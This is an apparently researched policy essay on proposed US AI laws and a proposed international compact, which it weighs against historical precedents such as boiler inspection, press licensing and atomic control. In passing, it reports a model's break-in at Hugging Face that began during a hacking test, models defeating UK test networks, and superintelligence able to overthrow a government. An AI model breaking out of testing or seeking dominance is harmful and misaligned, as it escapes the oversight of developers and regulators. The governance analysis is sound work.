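None of the six American proposals is law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes AI legislation as hard to pass because Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry. According to Lau and colleagues, the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If everyone is present, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

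For now, the federal government relies mainly on voluntary measures. In June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary vetting of advanced models, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. In September the heads of six AI and chip companies signed an accord with the president that includes internal and external audits.

### Licences and evaluators

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the MONITOR, SAFE and FRONTIER bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before release. SAFE would require government staff to test models before a company used them, even internally, and would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against other people. SAFE would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

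The American boiler law of 1852 is the most encouraging precedent for these bills, because government inspectors examined private machines and deaths fell sharply. But MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave testing to independent verification organisations, and the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December. If companies can choose and pay their own examiners, the arrangement may repeat the mistake of 1838, when boiler inspectors depended on fees from boat owners. SAFE would avoid this by using government evaluators.

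In a review of one plan for approval before release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that testing by the government itself could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier companies. It also warns that approval works only if the regulator has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. Elizabeth I's rules on printing had a similar weakness, since for years hardly any printers got the required licences.

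The comparison with boilers is weakest in testing. AI developers have nothing as simple and safe as the cold-water test, and the break-in at Hugging Face began during a test of the model's hacking ability. A regulator would therefore have to make sure that the tests were safe as well as the models.

A boiler also stayed much the same between yearly inspections, whereas AI models improved quickly in 2026. In April a model beat the UK institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time, and by December two models had beaten its hardest one. Yet most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost at once, so the bill would offer some protection in the meantime.

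English press licensing is a closer precedent for models that anyone can download. Withdrawing approval will not recover files that people have already copied. Publishing software may also count as speech. Vermeer notes that free-speech protections made the legal basis for American encryption controls doubtful, and developers could challenge AI licences on similar grounds.

### A ban on superintelligence

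A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence. A summary quoted by WLRN defines this as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or AI capable enough to dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government. The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development.

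Anyone could recognise a violation of the Hague ban, but people already disagree about whether current AI matches human thinking. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) argues that the bill would cover existing systems. The bill's wording about dominating humans is clearer, but nobody could safely confirm that a system had that ability. Banning precursors is a sensible response because it stops developers well before the danger point, though most of the argument would then be about which precursors to list.

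The Hague ban ended when airships became useful weapons and several powers refused to renew it. An American ban on superintelligence would be easier to enforce at home, because the government has authority over companies, as it did when it banned private ownership of plutonium in 1946. But it would not apply to Chinese developers. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A national ban could still delay superintelligence, but probably only while foreign developers stayed behind.

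On 30 November Amodei proposed milder rules, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Casar replied that AI too powerful for humans to control must be banned. In November he also called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

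A rule about how companies develop AI may be easier to enforce than one about how intelligent the AI is, because inspectors could watch the work. But AP reports that frontier models already write code for their own developers. A law would have to specify how much of the development work a human must do, and SAFE leaves that to the regulator.

Biologists kept to a pause on certain genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s, when they were few and agreed on the risks. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies despite his country's rules, and he went to prison for three years. Other researchers had known about the work without stopping it. The AI industry is larger and richer than either group of biologists, so a ban would depend heavily on employees willing to report violations.

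### Should the public own AI?

Sanders's other major proposal is a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. According to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026), the companies would pay in shares, which would go into a public fund. A seven-person commission would use the shares' votes to block harmful decisions. Sanders expects the fund to be worth nearly $7 trillion and to pay out 5 per cent a year, or about $350 billion. If all of that went on direct payments, each American would get a little over $1,000 a year.

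TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gives the bill virtually no chance of passing. Critics point out that Norway's national fund, which Sanders admires, never takes more than 10 per cent of a public company. Sanders says the public cannot lose money even if share prices crash. Taxpayers would not lose an investment, since they would not have bought the shares, but any programme that relied on the dividends could lose its funding.

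Sanders's plan is closer to Britain's nationalisation of electricity, which was mostly about costs and efficiency, than to the atomic monopoly. It could make safety harder to enforce, because a government that has promised everyone $1,000 a year from AI companies has a strong reason to let them grow. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict when it had to both promote and regulate reactors. Sanders's commission would need to be quite separate from whoever licensed the models.

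A small stake seems worse from this point of view. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump is open to deals like the government's purchase of about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, which came without a board seat. OpenAI has reportedly discussed a 5 per cent stake. Such a deal would give the government a financial interest in the company's growth but very little control over its actions.

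Other people want full state ownership because AI is dangerous. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not be left to oligarchs. Italy's Five Star Movement has called for state-run AI to protect public institutions from the power of large technology companies. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) objects that the proposal confuses state ownership with national control over data, which private Italian or European firms could also provide.

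Adam Thierer argues against all of these ideas in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He says officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support, whereas markets discover what works through competition. He also points to the history of communications, where government protection created monopolies and left consumers with fewer options. Thierer prefers broad taxes and general regulations. His examples are a good reason not to nationalise ordinary AI products, but they are less relevant to systems that could cause a catastrophe. The case for government ownership of plutonium, for example, never depended on better service for customers.

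Taking over the atomic industry in 1946 was also much easier than taking over AI would be, because little of the industry was privately owned. Anthropic alone was worth $965 billion by June 2026. Owning the plutonium gave the government control over what a bomb-maker needed, but a government that bought every American AI company would still not control foreign developers or models that people had already downloaded.

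*National Security Case for AI* (2024) has a more modest plan, which combines publicly owned computing, data and model development with utility-style regulation of private AI companies. This is a bit like Britain's grid board of 1926, which worked with existing power stations instead of replacing them. A public laboratory could also train regulators, which was one reason the designers of the 1946 plan for atomic energy wanted an international authority to do its own research.

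The strongest safety argument for government control is that fewer developers would mean fewer chances of an accident or deliberate misuse. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), takes this argument seriously but warns that government control could also put enormous power in a few dangerous hands and turn competition between companies into a more hostile race between countries. It leaves open whether government control would be good overall. The atomic precedent supports both concerns, since state ownership kept bombs away from private owners but did not stop the government from building thousands of them.

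### A compact between governments

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a Manchester Compact in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles before a dedicated British AI law.

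The plan for disclosure and independent checks resembles the practice in aviation, where countries have long shared accident reports. A crash report seldom helps an enemy, but a report on an AI break-in might reveal how well a country's models can attack computers. Governments may therefore share information about ordinary failures but hide the most serious ones, much as the Soviet Union refused atomic inspections that would have revealed bombing targets.

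The promise of human control is more like the Hague ban, which had no inspectors. A government could sign it sincerely and still disagree with others about how much control a human must have. But governments would give up much less under the Compact than under the Baruch Plan, so they have less reason to refuse.

If the Compact led to real inspections, they would probably have to start with chips and large data centres. The forum post on government control suggests that the United States and China could together limit the spread of dangerous AI, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons, and share the wealth from AI with countries that held back. This might restrain smaller countries. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the superpowers keep their bombs, so it is a poor guide to stopping a race between the two leaders.

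### The case for acting early, and the objections

The main argument for early control is that nobody can compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that insurance and compensation funds assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards. It concludes that frontier AI needs licences, independent tests and a legal power to stop development. Boiler explosions, by contrast, each killed a limited number of people and left evidence about what to fix.

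Waiting may also make control harder, as Collingridge would have predicted. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of it, or some $414 billion. Pausing would therefore be very expensive for the company, and its shareholders will have a reason to oppose any law that requires it.

A letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) adds that government, not the companies, must set binding standards. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, takes the opposite view in BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes in AI*. He would let companies develop products and rely on existing laws when something goes wrong. That is reasonable for most uses of AI, where mistakes are small enough to learn from, but it is a poor answer to the argument about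 catastrophes.

Critics of early control worry that it gives officials too much power. The next government would also inherit that power, a complaint the Commons made about press licensing in 1695. But the government is already stopping models without a law designed for that purpose. According to Lieu's office, the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models. A statute that required written reasons and allowed appeals could limit officials more than they are limited now. All three of the main bills would also leave stronger state laws in force, so the federal regulator would not have sole authority.

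Another worry is that rules will protect the largest companies from competition, as they protected the Stationers. The R Street Institute expects firms to court officials and then use government protection to keep rivals out. Supporters reply that the rules would apply only to the largest companies. The Office of Rep. Obernolte, who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, said the act would spare smaller innovators because it covered only developers that spend heavily on AI research. That limit addresses the concern about small firms fairly well, but big firms could still shape the rules that apply to them.

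Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that Anthropic's draft would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, has almost the same threshold. Ordinary laws would still apply below the threshold, so Ackerman is unfair to take Anthropic's figure to mean that the company would permit a model to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. But a high threshold suits developers, so legislators should ask for an independent estimate of where it ought to be. Industry support doesn't necessarily make a law bad. Many steamboat owners backed the law of 1852, and it saved lives.

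Early rules often target the wrong harm, and this may be the hardest objection to answer. Britain's red flag law was written for heavy steam engines and then slowed light cars. The AI Kill Switch Act may have a similar problem. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

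Yet Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems offered to other people and incidents outside structured testing. The break-in that prompted the bill began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill probably would not have covered it. Michael doubted that any regulation would have prevented the break-in, but a rule about how companies isolate the models they are testing might have helped.

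Legislators can reduce this risk by letting a regulator update technical standards while Congress decides the aims and limits. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, describes the SAFE AI Act as built to adapt in this way. But a flexible law gives officials more discretion, which makes the worry about concentrated power more serious. An expiry date would help with both problems, because Congress would have to review how officials had used their powers and whether the rules still fitted the technology. However, the Hague ban also had an expiry date, and it ran out just before aircraft became useful for bombing.
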